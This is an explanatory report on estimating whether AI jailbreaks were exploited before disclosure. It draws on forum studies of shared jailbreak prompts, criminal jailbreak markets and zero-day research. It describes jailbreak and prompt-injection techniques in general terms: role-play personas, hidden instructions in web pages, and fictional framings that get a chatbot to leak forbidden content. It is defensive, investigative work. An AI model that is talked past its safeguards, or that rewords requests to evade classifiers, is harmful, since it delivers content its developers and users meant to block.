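# Estimating whether an AI jailbreak was exploited before it was disclosed

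## What it means to ask whether a jailbreak was already in use

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop harmful answers or actions. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer, and many people look for ways around those refusals. Some are researchers who report what they find so that the developer can fix it. Such a report shows that the jailbreak exists, but not whether somebody else found it earlier and used it to do harm.

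Developers and governments need at least a rough idea of whether a jailbreak was already in use to decide how fast to react. The reaction can be drastic. A reported jailbreak led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, three days after its release in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Computer security has a similar, older problem with zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers use before the maker or the public knows of them. Most of the available methods come from computer security and fit AI models imperfectly.

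### The basic terms

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and the library has told it never to give away an ending. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name. The reader then jailbreaks it, harmlessly in this case, by asking for a letter of complaint from the murderer's landlady, written after the trial, and the letter names the murderer.

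A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, not just one or a few. How wide the range must be is a matter of judgment. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a scale that separates jailbreaks that work on one prompt, on many prompts in one domain, and on many prompts across several domains. Anthropic calls a prompt universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors.

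Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, so that the system follows them. For example, a novelist might hide white text on a web page telling any chatbot to recommend the novelist's book first. The person using the chatbot has done nothing wrong and may be the victim. The trick works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

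A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. The library could add one that blocks any answer naming a culprit. It would stop the landlady's letter, but probably also an innocent answer about a real murder trial in the local history collection. The false-positive rate of a classifier or a search is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Commercial systems work in stages to keep costs down. In a design that Anthropic described in January 2026, a check of the model's internal activity that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation.

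### The dates in a loophole's life

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the life of a software flaw as a sequence of dates, from the release of the faulty program to the day the last customer installs the patch. Six dates matter for a jailbreak.

A jailbreak can first be used when the developer opens a model, or a new version of its safeguards, to users. The equivalent in software is the release of the flawed version. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, measures time from that release.

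First discovery is the day somebody finds the loophole. Unlike a software flaw, which has to exist before anyone can find it, a jailbreak technique can be older than the model it defeats. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. A new model can therefore have a loophole that someone already knows when it is released.

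The date of first malicious use is widely sought but rarely known. For software, Bilge and Dumitras held that it is generally impossible to know when the vendor or the criminals discovered a flaw, or even who discovered it first.

The private report to the vendor may precede publication by months. Aliyeva recounts in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard, a British security company, found jailbreaks in two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again about a week later, and the press covered the story in October.

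Some jailbreaks are never publicly disclosed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe reward programs at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both programs require secrecy from participants, and Anthropic's secrecy terms apply even to jailbreaks it has since fixed.

A fix may not close the loophole in every copy of a model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for all its users at once, but developers cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

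An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | A company releases a chatbot. |
| March 9 | A hobbyist finds a jailbreak and shows it to a private chat group. |
| March 20 | A researcher finds the same jailbreak independently. |
| March 24 | The researcher reports it to the company. |
| April 2 | A member of the chat group uses it to write scam emails. |
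| April 10 | The company blocks the technique on its own service. |
| April 20 | A second scammer uses it on another firm's app, which still runs the March version. |
| May 14 | The researcher publishes the finding. |

Whether anyone exploited this jailbreak before disclosure depends on which event counts as disclosure. Nobody exploited it before the researcher reported it to the company, since the first scam came nine days after the report, but two people did before publication. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no misuse before the report, and a newspaper could truthfully write that scammers had the technique for six weeks before the public heard of it.

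The term "zero-day" has the same ambiguity. Bilge and Dumitras count any attack before public disclosure, so both scams would qualify. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated software repair, a flaw stops being a zero-day once the vendor releases a patch, which would exclude the scam of April 20.

The pre-disclosure window is the time from when a loophole could first be used to when it was made public, here the 74 days from March 1 to May 14. Prior exploitation is malicious use inside that window, so both scams count. Publication is a practical end point because it usually leaves a dated record. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them and a patch for 15.7%, but could not date the report to the vendor for any. However, ending the window at publication mixes attacks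 that nobody could have stopped with attacks that happened while the vendor already had the report.

### Four questions that people run together

"Was it already in use?" can mean any of the following:

- Did anyone else know the technique?
- Did anyone use it?
- Was the use malicious?
- Did it cause harm that the attacker could not otherwise have done?

People often know about a jailbreak without using it. A paid tester may know one and not be allowed to discuss it. Rival developers may know it too, since member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). Researchers who work on flaw reporting have moved some way toward separate terms for knowledge and use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as something that may or may not have caused harm already, and an incident as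 a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had to correct a measurement that confused knowledge of a flaw with its use. At first, 40% of their exploitation dates came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, because the software that collected the entries had recorded each publication of code as an attack. After the correction, the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

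Whether a prompt is malicious depends on who sent it and why. A security tester with a client's permission and a criminal hacker can send a model the same words. In explaining the classifiers on Fable 5, Anthropic says that context and authorization separate legitimate from harmful use in much of this work, and neither has to appear in the prompt.

Measuring the harm a jailbreak added means comparing it with the other tools the attacker had. Anthropic calls this difference capability gain in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and any jailbreak that scores zero on it gets the lowest overall rating. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. The right baseline for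 an estimate of prior exploitation is therefore the set of tools available on the day of the attack, which an investigator working years later has to reconstruct.

A dispute over extremist use of chatbots concerned the difference between malicious use and added harm. Antonia Juelich, a researcher in Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described help from chatbots with explosive devices, weapons repair and battlefield tactics, and Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking among the methods they reported for getting around safeguards. Google, which has an interest in the outcome of the dispute, replied that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses not specific or detailed enough to lead to misuse, according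 to a New York Times passage reposted at skybrian-links.exe.xyz. The interviews are good evidence of malicious use but weaker evidence of added harm, since a former fighter who says a chatbot helped can hardly know what the group would have managed with manuals and web searches.

Each question presupposes a yes to the one before, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that someone else knew a jailbreak, a 50% chance that any of those people used it, a 30% chance that some of that use was malicious, and a 20% chance that the malicious use added harm. The chance of prior exploitation is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%, and the chance of added harm is 2.4%. So it can be almost certain that someone else had a jailbreak and still likely that it did no extra damage.

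### Possible earlier finders, and where traces lie

Hobbyists find jailbreaks for amusement or reputation, and many post them on social media. Paid testers find them under contract or for a reward. Criminals look for help with fraud and hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Intelligence services and other state-backed groups have the staff to search systematically and good reason to keep quiet about what they find. Extremists can learn techniques from one another. ISIS has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

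Whether any of them could plausibly have found the jailbreak earlier depends on how hard it was to find. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organization FAR.AI tested four leading models. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Everyone on the list could afford to look for a jailbreak that costs a few hundred dollars to find.

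Evidence of earlier use may lie in several places, and each kind bears on different questions:

- Public posts, on forums and social media, establish that someone knew a technique by a certain date. They seldom establish what readers did with it.
- Victims' machines may hold malicious files, or the emails and documents that carried a prompt injection.
- Network captures, which are stored recordings of internet traffic, can preserve an attack that nobody recognized at the time. Encryption usually hides the words of a conversation with a chatbot.
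- Provider logs hold the prompts and the model's answers, for as long as the retention period lasts.
- Attackers' own devices can hold whole conversations, along with the plans that reveal their purpose, but only investigators who catch the attacker, or get hold of a leak, will see them.

Testimony, such as the interviews with former Boko Haram members, can fill some of the gaps, with the usual weaknesses of memory and motive.

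### Why a jailbreak leaves fainter traces than a software exploit

A software attack has to reach the victim's computer, and it often arrives as a file. Every file has a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, so an investigator who learns that a file is malicious can search old records for the same fingerprint. Bilge and Dumitras found zero-day attacks this way. Their method missed an average of eight known zero-days a year, and they traced those misses to web attacks, malware that changes its form, attacks that involve no program file, and attacks on a few chosen targets.

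Past use of a jailbreak is hard to detect because a jailbreak is ordinary text that never needs to reach a victim's machine, and a scam email written by a jailbroken model looks like any other scam email. David C warns developers against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has infinite ways to rephrase. The same problem affects a retrospective search, which is a search of stored records for a loophole's use once investigators know what to look for. A search for the researcher's exact wording will miss earlier use by someone who phrased the same idea differently.

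A looser search catches more rewordings of a jailbreak, but it also flags more harmless conversations. If a provider holds 100 million conversations and its search wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, its staff will face about 100,000 false alarms. Ten real cases would be very hard to spot among them. The prevalence of the misuse, meaning its share of all conversations, would be one in ten million.

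Successful jailbreaks are also the least likely to appear in past alerts, since getting past the safeguards often means getting past the classifier that raises the alert. An empty result therefore means little without some idea of the search's detection power, the chance that it would have found prior exploitation if it had happened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy similarly argue that, for software, a lack of exploitation evidence does not establish that no exploitation occurred.

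Every use of a model on its provider's own computers passes through one place where the provider can store the full text, an advantage software makers rarely have. David C recommends that organizations consider logging the complete input and output of their AI systems, and adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so their failed attempts may reveal them early.

Openly downloadable models remove much of that advantage, because people can misuse them on their own hardware without leaving a record with the developer. They can also practice on these models, keeping their failed attempts private, and then take the jailbreak to a commercial service. If the technique transfers, the provider's logs may hold only one conversation, in which the jailbreak worked the first time.

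## Jailbreak prompts posted on public forums, 2022 to 2026

People have posted jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reddit soon had a forum dedicated to them, which drew almost 13,000 members in six months. Most of these posts are dated, so an investigator who learns of a jailbreak can check whether somebody had already published it.

### The first large collection

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of jailbreaks that the public had shared. It takes its title from the best-known jailbreak of the time, a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The study covers prompts dated from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, three websites where users swap prompts, and six servers on the chat platform Discord that people can enter only through an invitation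 link.

The team mostly relied on posters to identify jailbreaks. On the website FlowGPT it counted prompts that users had tagged "jailbreak", and on Reddit's jailbreaking forum it counted every prompt. This gave 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts, or about 9%. Three people then labeled a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a narrower definition of a jailbreak when they re-sorted the published data to train a jailbreak detector. They started with 2,674 entries labeled as jailbreaks, more than the earlier count of 1,405, probably because the same prompt appears on several sites and dates. They discarded 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, often long stories meant to draw sexual content out of a chatbot, and kept only 938 as universal jailbreaks. A raw count of posted jailbreaks can therefore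 be almost three times the number that would help with an arbitrary harmful request.

Most of the posters seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Only 28 accounts continued sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts by asking six models 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as fraud and malware. They asked each question with and without jailbreaks from the 11 largest families of similar prompts. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, largely because it usually answered those in categories such as political campaigning and legal advice. With a jailbreak it answered 69% on average, and the best prompts got an answer almost every time. For fraud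 questions, jailbreaks raised the rate from under 1% to 63%.

Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. The main tests used a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so they do not establish that the prompt worked throughout that period. Success rates hardly changed on the June version, but the average fell to 10% on the version OpenAI released in November. That version refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt, so the team suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known prompts. Small changes in wording raised the best success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

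Those models are long obsolete, and a prompt copied from a forum now rarely works on a leading model. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, altered each in dozens of ways and tried them on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts succeeded. The drop from 69% is only a rough guide, because the paper's figures do not all agree and its test differs from the 2023 one.

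Specialists at laboratories such as the UK's AI Security Institute can still jailbreak the models, and the jailbreaks they find may never appear on a forum. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its defenses had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The next month the institute developed an automated method that refines an attack using only the model's responses. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

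### What a dated post proves

A jailbreak was discovered no later than the date it was posted, and possibly earlier, since the poster may have found it months before or copied it from somewhere else. Counting the poster and every other account that reports using it gives a minimum number of people who had it, unless one person runs several accounts. CNAS's proposed severity scale includes the spread of a jailbreak, called "diffusion", which ranges from a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can read. A publicly posted jailbreak is at the top of that range.

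A post's date needs checking, because users and site owners can alter or delete posts. Third-party copies are more reliable. Piet and colleagues dated prompts on JailbreakChat, a site where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, from 188 copies that the Internet Archive saved during 2023. They treated each prompt as appearing on the day its votes peaked, which suits a study of when jailbreaks become popular. An estimate of prior exploitation should instead use the first copy that contains the prompt, or it will miss the earliest users.

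A jailbreak can also become public long after people start sharing it privately. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. People sharing it on Discord had asked others not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers could read these messages because they had found the servers through a public directory. Such a study can't collect prompts from groups that don't advertise. In the previous section's invented timeline, the hobbyist showed the jailbreak only to a private chat group, so a search of public forums would have found nothing before May 14, by which time two scammers had already used it.

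A post gives investigators some wording to look for in a retrospective search. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ran it on those from the following nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as jailbreaks changed. This slow decline in detection is encouraging for searches of old records, but nearly all the test jailbreaks came from public posts, so it is unclear how well the detector would recognize a technique that a private group had kept to itself.

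### Tactics that users invent without posting them

Chat logs can record jailbreak attempts that users never post on forums. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been asked to attack the models. The researchers took conversations flagged by an automated moderation tool and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for those tactics and for new ones, such as hiding a request in humor. It found 105,438 examples, which software sorted into 5,688 groups.

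The same procedure found 510 groups of tactics in 666 of the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected. The logs supplied 25 times as many prompts, so the comparison favors them. A tactic is also only one part of a jailbreak and may not defeat a well-defended model. Even so, the posted sample can account for fewer than a tenth of the groups in the logs. Taken separately, the two collections of logs contained 2,526 and 3,903 groups. These add up to more than the combined total, so several hundred tactics seem to have appeared in both. Users may have found them independently or read the same posts.

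A researcher who reports a simple jailbreak should therefore expect that some user has already tried something like it, perhaps without thinking of it as a jailbreak. This may not hold for complicated jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and suggested that academic research may be the only source of novel, highly complex jailbreaks. But the paper appeared in July 2025, before the AI Security Institute had its automated method, and criminals or intelligence services with enough skill could also automate the search.

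### Criminal forums and markets in 2025 and 2026

Security companies' counts of criminal posts about AI differ enormously. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the threat-intelligence firm KELA found that discussion of jailbreaks had risen 52% in a year and mentions of malicious AI tools had tripled. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted more than 22 million illicit posts discussing or advertising AI in the first half of 2026, while the Russian firm BI.ZONE analyzed about 7,400 for *Threat Zone 2026*. These companies sell protection against the threats they count, and a post that mentions AI may have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

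For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) picked out about 98,000 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts, and analyzed some 3,200 of them by hand. They later added threads up to July 2026. They found that discussion of chatbots built or altered for crime had fallen since early 2024, whereas KELA counted a sharp rise that year. The difference may partly be because KELA also covers Telegram channels and counts mentions, which a few busy advertisers can multiply.

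By late 2024, forum users were complaining that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many turned to weaker models they could run offline, where jailbreaks keep working. In 2026, the methods they shared for mainstream models became more elaborate. A prompt that stops working within a week gives criminals little time to exploit it, though the same technique may still work in a reworded prompt.

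Jailbreaks are still sold. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that was consolidating by the end of 2025 around "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which customers pay for access to a jailbroken model. ReliaQuest, another security company, reports that jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are sold alongside discounted accounts. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that a Telegram user claimed on June 8, 2026 to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, and that a forum user claimed two days later to have bypassed the restrictions of the newly released Fable 5. ZeroFox presented both as claims and cautioned that it cannot always verify its sources.

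The posts may also be becoming less frequent for reasons unrelated to how much people use jailbreaks. Flashpoint's analysts see more criminals running AI tools on their own machines, which reduces their need for underground forums.

### From "posted" to "exploited"

Sellers of jailbreaks have good reason to exaggerate. WormGPT was a chatbot sold to criminals as free of safeguards. Its creator shut it down in August 2023, according to the security company Rapid7, but copycats still use the name. Hughes and colleagues quote the self-described developers of a similar product, who admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also describe 2023 research by Lin and others, who examined 212 such services and found only eight underlying systems. In 2026, scams offering fake access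 to Claude increased notably on the forums. An advertisement for a jailbreak may therefore be evidence only of fraud.

Many people jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of about 900 chatbot users, 13.4% had tried it for entertainment, 14.2% to explore the chatbot's limits, and 13.2% to get information it had refused to give. Respondents could give more than one reason. The last figure doesn't measure malicious use, since chatbots also refuse harmless requests.

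On criminal forums, Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that jailbroken chatbots had helped anyone learn hacking or write working attack tools. People who succeed may keep quiet, but Hughes and colleagues argue that a member who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain status and customers, and that members do discuss the areas where AI helps them, such as mass-producing web pages for advertising money. The lack of reported successes is therefore fairly good evidence about small-time hackers, but much weaker evidence about organized crime groups and intelligence services, which the study left out.

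Fraudsters' posts follow a similar pattern. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted posts on Dread, a dark-web forum, by the stage of the crime they concerned. In the stages where fraudsters carry out the fraud and extract the money, AI came up 8 times in more than 1,000 recorded events, first appearing 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Most discussion of AI concerned an earlier, preparatory stage.

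Posts occasionally document harm. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a 2023 advertisement for fake nude pictures of real people at a dollar each, which they attribute to a jailbroken or poorly guarded image model. Advertisements like this are better evidence of malicious use than prompts, although this one did not identify the technique.

A dated post by someone else answers only the first of the four questions that make up "was it already in use?", which is whether anyone else knew. With the invented figures from the previous section, replacing the 80% chance that someone knew with certainty raises the chance of prior exploitation from 12% to 15%. But a public post also adds to the number of people who might use the jailbreak, so the other figures should rise too. Suppose all 13,500 members of Reddit's jailbreaking forum, its size when Shen and colleagues studied it, see a prompt and independently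 decide whether to use it maliciously before disclosure. The chance that at least one does is about 13% if each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, and 74% if each has a one in 10,000 chance. None of these surveys and forum studies measured each person's chance of malicious use, so an investigator who finds an old post still needs records of what people did with it.

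## Software attacks found in old antivirus records

Antivirus companies hold some of the records needed to investigate past attacks on software flaws. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then researchers at the antivirus company Symantec, searched such records for malicious files that had reached customers' computers before the public knew of the flaws those files exploited. Their paper, *Before We Knew It* (2012), remains the standard attempt to measure zero-day attacks after they happened.

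### From a published flaw to the first sighting of a file

Bilge and Dumitras worked backward from flaws that had already become public:

1. They started with a public database of known flaws. Each flaw has a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalog. They considered only Windows and programs written for it.
2. They looked up each number on Symantec's public website about viruses and worms to learn which threats exploited the flaw. They removed names too general to identify one flaw, such as "Trojan horse", by hand.
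3. Antivirus software recognizes a threat by a signature, a pattern that can match many slightly different files. From records of 225 million detections on 9 million computers, they collected the fingerprints of all the files that had matched each signature.
4. They looked for those fingerprints in a separate history of program files that customers had downloaded since February 2008. If any of the files appeared there before the flaw's disclosure date, they counted a zero-day attack.

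The last step was possible only because Symantec had recorded both harmless and malicious files. Customers who opted into its reputation system sent in a report on each program they downloaded. By 2011 the system held 32 billion reports about roughly 300 million different files on 11 million computers. Antivirus alerts alone would not have worked, because the software raises no alert about a threat it doesn't yet recognize. The reputation system logged those files anyway, so an investigator could go back to them once a signature existed.

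### What the search found

Bilge and Dumitraș identified 18 zero-days, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure. The mean was 312 days and the median was eight months, according to Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*. These durations are minimums, because attackers may have used a flaw before the first file that Symantec recorded. In the longest attack, on a flaw disclosed in July 2010, the first recorded use was almost at the start of the records, so the attack may well have begun earlier.

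Most of the attacks were small. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files appeared on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After disclosure, the number of distinct malicious files exploiting these flaws grew by between 183 and 85,000 a day, and Bilge and Dumitras estimated that attack volume rose up to 100,000-fold. Some of the new files were probably old ones repackaged to look different, but they doubted that repackaging could explain so large a rise. Of the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, 42% were exploited within 30 days.

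An investigator therefore needs an accurate disclosure date. If the date is a week too late, a handful of real early attacks could be lost among thousands of copycat attacks.

### How much the search missed

Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days over the same four years. Seven of the 18 that Bilge and Dumitras found were already known. If all seven were on the analysts' list, the automated search found seven of 43, giving it a detection power of about 16%.

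That figure allows a rough estimate of the total, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the 18 zero-days are about 16% of all those that existed, the total is about 110. Bilge and Dumitras more cautiously suggested that there were perhaps more than twice as many as previously thought. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but analysts and automated searches both find large attacks more easily than small ones, so the true total was probably higher than 110.

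Besides attacks that involved no program file, the search tended to miss those with few victims, because it covered only Symantec's customers. If one computer in 100 sends in reports and attackers choose their victims at random, an attack on 1,000 computers would almost certainly appear in the records. The chance falls to 63% for an attack on 100 computers and to under 10% for an attack on ten.

The search also depended on somebody eventually recognizing the malware. If attackers used one program before disclosure and a completely different one afterward, and no analyst ever examined the first, it had no signature and the search could not find it.

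Signatures can also make an attack look older than it was. A signature for a malware family may match an early version that did not yet exploit the flaw. This may have happened with Conficker, a worm that Bilge and Dumitras describe as infecting about 370,000 computers without being detected. Histories of the worm usually date it to November 2008, a month after Microsoft disclosed and patched the flaw.

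### Zero-days in 2025 and 2026

Google's threat intelligence group publishes a yearly count of exploited zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google counted an average of 11 a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, with 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

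Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was available. Bilge and Dumitras used public disclosure as the cutoff, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Google's totals may also change as investigators discover past incidents.

Some of those discoveries come from searches much like Symantec's. In late September 2025, extortionists emailed executives at many organizations, claiming to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Google's investigators then found that the attackers had been exploiting a flaw in the software since at least August 9, weeks before a patch existed, and found suspicious activity from July 10. In another case, people uploaded several odd image files to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, between July 2024 and February 2025. A lead from Meta later brought the files to Google's attention. They contained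 an attack that exploited a flaw in Samsung phones, but Google has not confirmed that anyone used the flaw before it was patched.

A low count can mean few attacks or poor visibility. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks, such as routers. They think this is an underestimate, because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intrusions. Browser zero-days fell below 10% of the total, which they attribute partly to safer browsers and partly to attackers getting better at hiding.

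Where Google could identify the attackers, they were mostly professionals. In 2025, for the first time, it attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. It linked at least ten to espionage groups connected with China and nine to groups motivated by money. Hobbyists may account for more of the early use of jailbreaks, some of which are easy to find.

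### The base-rate trap

Other lists of exploited flaws are much longer than Google's. Google knew of 127 flaws exploited in 2025 (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added 245 to its official list that year (SecurityWeek, *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*, 2026). *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), from VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation from many organizations, counts 884 flaws whose first signs of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of these on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024.

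The 29% is a share of the flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws have no known exploitation. The headline of an article about it, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), could be misread as referring to all flaws. According to The Stack, 48,185 CVE entries appeared in 2025. The 256 flaws that attackers exploited by publication day are about 0.5% of that number.

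| | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 884 | 495 |
| Of these, exploited by publication day | 256 | 116 |
| Share of exploited flaws | 29% | 23% |
| CVE entries published | 48,185 | about 35,000 |
| Share of all published flaws | 0.53% | 0.33% |

The 2026 figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity reports that exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the CVE entries published, which implies a total of about 35,000 entries. The drop in the last row partly reflects a rise in new entries. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). More evidence of exploitation may also still emerge.

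The 29% and 0.5% figures are approximate. CVE publication is a stand-in for disclosure, because a software maker may announce a flaw before its entry appears. Some entries also don't describe distinct flaws. Jericho (2026) notes that VulnDB, a rival database, tracked 44,146 flaws in 2025, about 4,000 fewer than the CVE total. Using that number raises the share only from 0.53% to 0.58%. Using Google's count of 90 zero-days would lower it to about 0.2%.

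Undetected attacks matter more. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 these recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws on its list of exploited flaws. The list is much more complete than the decoy records because it draws on many sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one flaw. But even if the whole list had the 16% detection power of Symantec's file search, the true share for 2025 would be about 3% instead of 0.5%, still far below 29%.

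Which percentage to start from depends on what the investigator already knows. A jailbreak that a researcher reported, with no sign of misuse, resembles an ordinary published flaw, so the low figure is the better comparison. If criminals are known to have used the jailbreak at some point, the question is whether they started before or after disclosure, and the high figure is closer. Even 29% may be too low in that case, because many of the 884 flaws in VulnCheck (2026) are old, and only 47.7% have CVE numbers from 2025. If all 256 flaws exploited by publication day were in that 2025 group, they would make up about 61% of it.

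The starting estimate for a jailbreak should also be higher than 0.5%, because the CVE catalog includes thousands of flaws in obscure products that few criminals would bother to attack, while a jailbreak of a leading AI model gives access to something many people want. Software data cannot establish how much higher. A better comparison would be the share of previously reported jailbreaks that had malicious users before they were reported, but nobody has published that figure.

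### Which steps work for jailbreaks

An investigator can start from a published jailbreak as easily as from a published software flaw. However, no widely used catalog gives each jailbreak a number, so the investigator has to decide which reports describe the same technique.

Searching by signature and fingerprint does not work for jailbreaks. Copies of a malicious file are identical until somebody alters them, and one signature can often match the altered versions too. A jailbreak has no such fixed pattern. In the library example, a reader might ask the chatbot for a speech by the victim's gardener at the unveiling of a memorial bench instead of the landlady's letter. The two requests share almost no words, but both get the chatbot to reveal the ending through a document that a character writes after the crime is solved.

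An investigator looking for past uses of a jailbreak must therefore search for a method rather than a specific string of text. They could describe the method to a language model and have it read old conversations, or train a classifier on many rewordings of the jailbreak.

A matching conversation is also weaker evidence than a matching file. Files with matching fingerprints are almost certainly identical, and a file built to attack a computer is usually malicious, but a conversation that resembles a jailbreak may be harmless, so a person or another model has to read it and judge its purpose. Searching for harmful answers as well as suspicious requests would help, because an attacker can reword a prompt more freely than the instructions it is meant to produce.

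A provider's stored conversations are a close equivalent of Symantec's history of downloaded files, and they can cover every user, not only those who agreed to send in reports. But if the provider doesn't keep them long enough, misuse can look more recent than it was or go undetected. For example, if the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and somebody has been misusing a jailbreak for eight months, the median duration in Symantec's data, the records would show only the last month of misuse. They would contain no trace of a scammer who had stopped five weeks earlier.

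Providers could also measure their own detection power, as the comparison with the analysts' list did for Symantec. They often employ testers to attack their models, so they could run a search that includes testers' conversations known to contain jailbreaks, without telling the searchers which ones they were. If the search found 45 of 50, its detection power for the testers' jailbreaks would be about 90%. It would probably be lower for criminals' jailbreaks, which may be worded unlike anything the testers tried.

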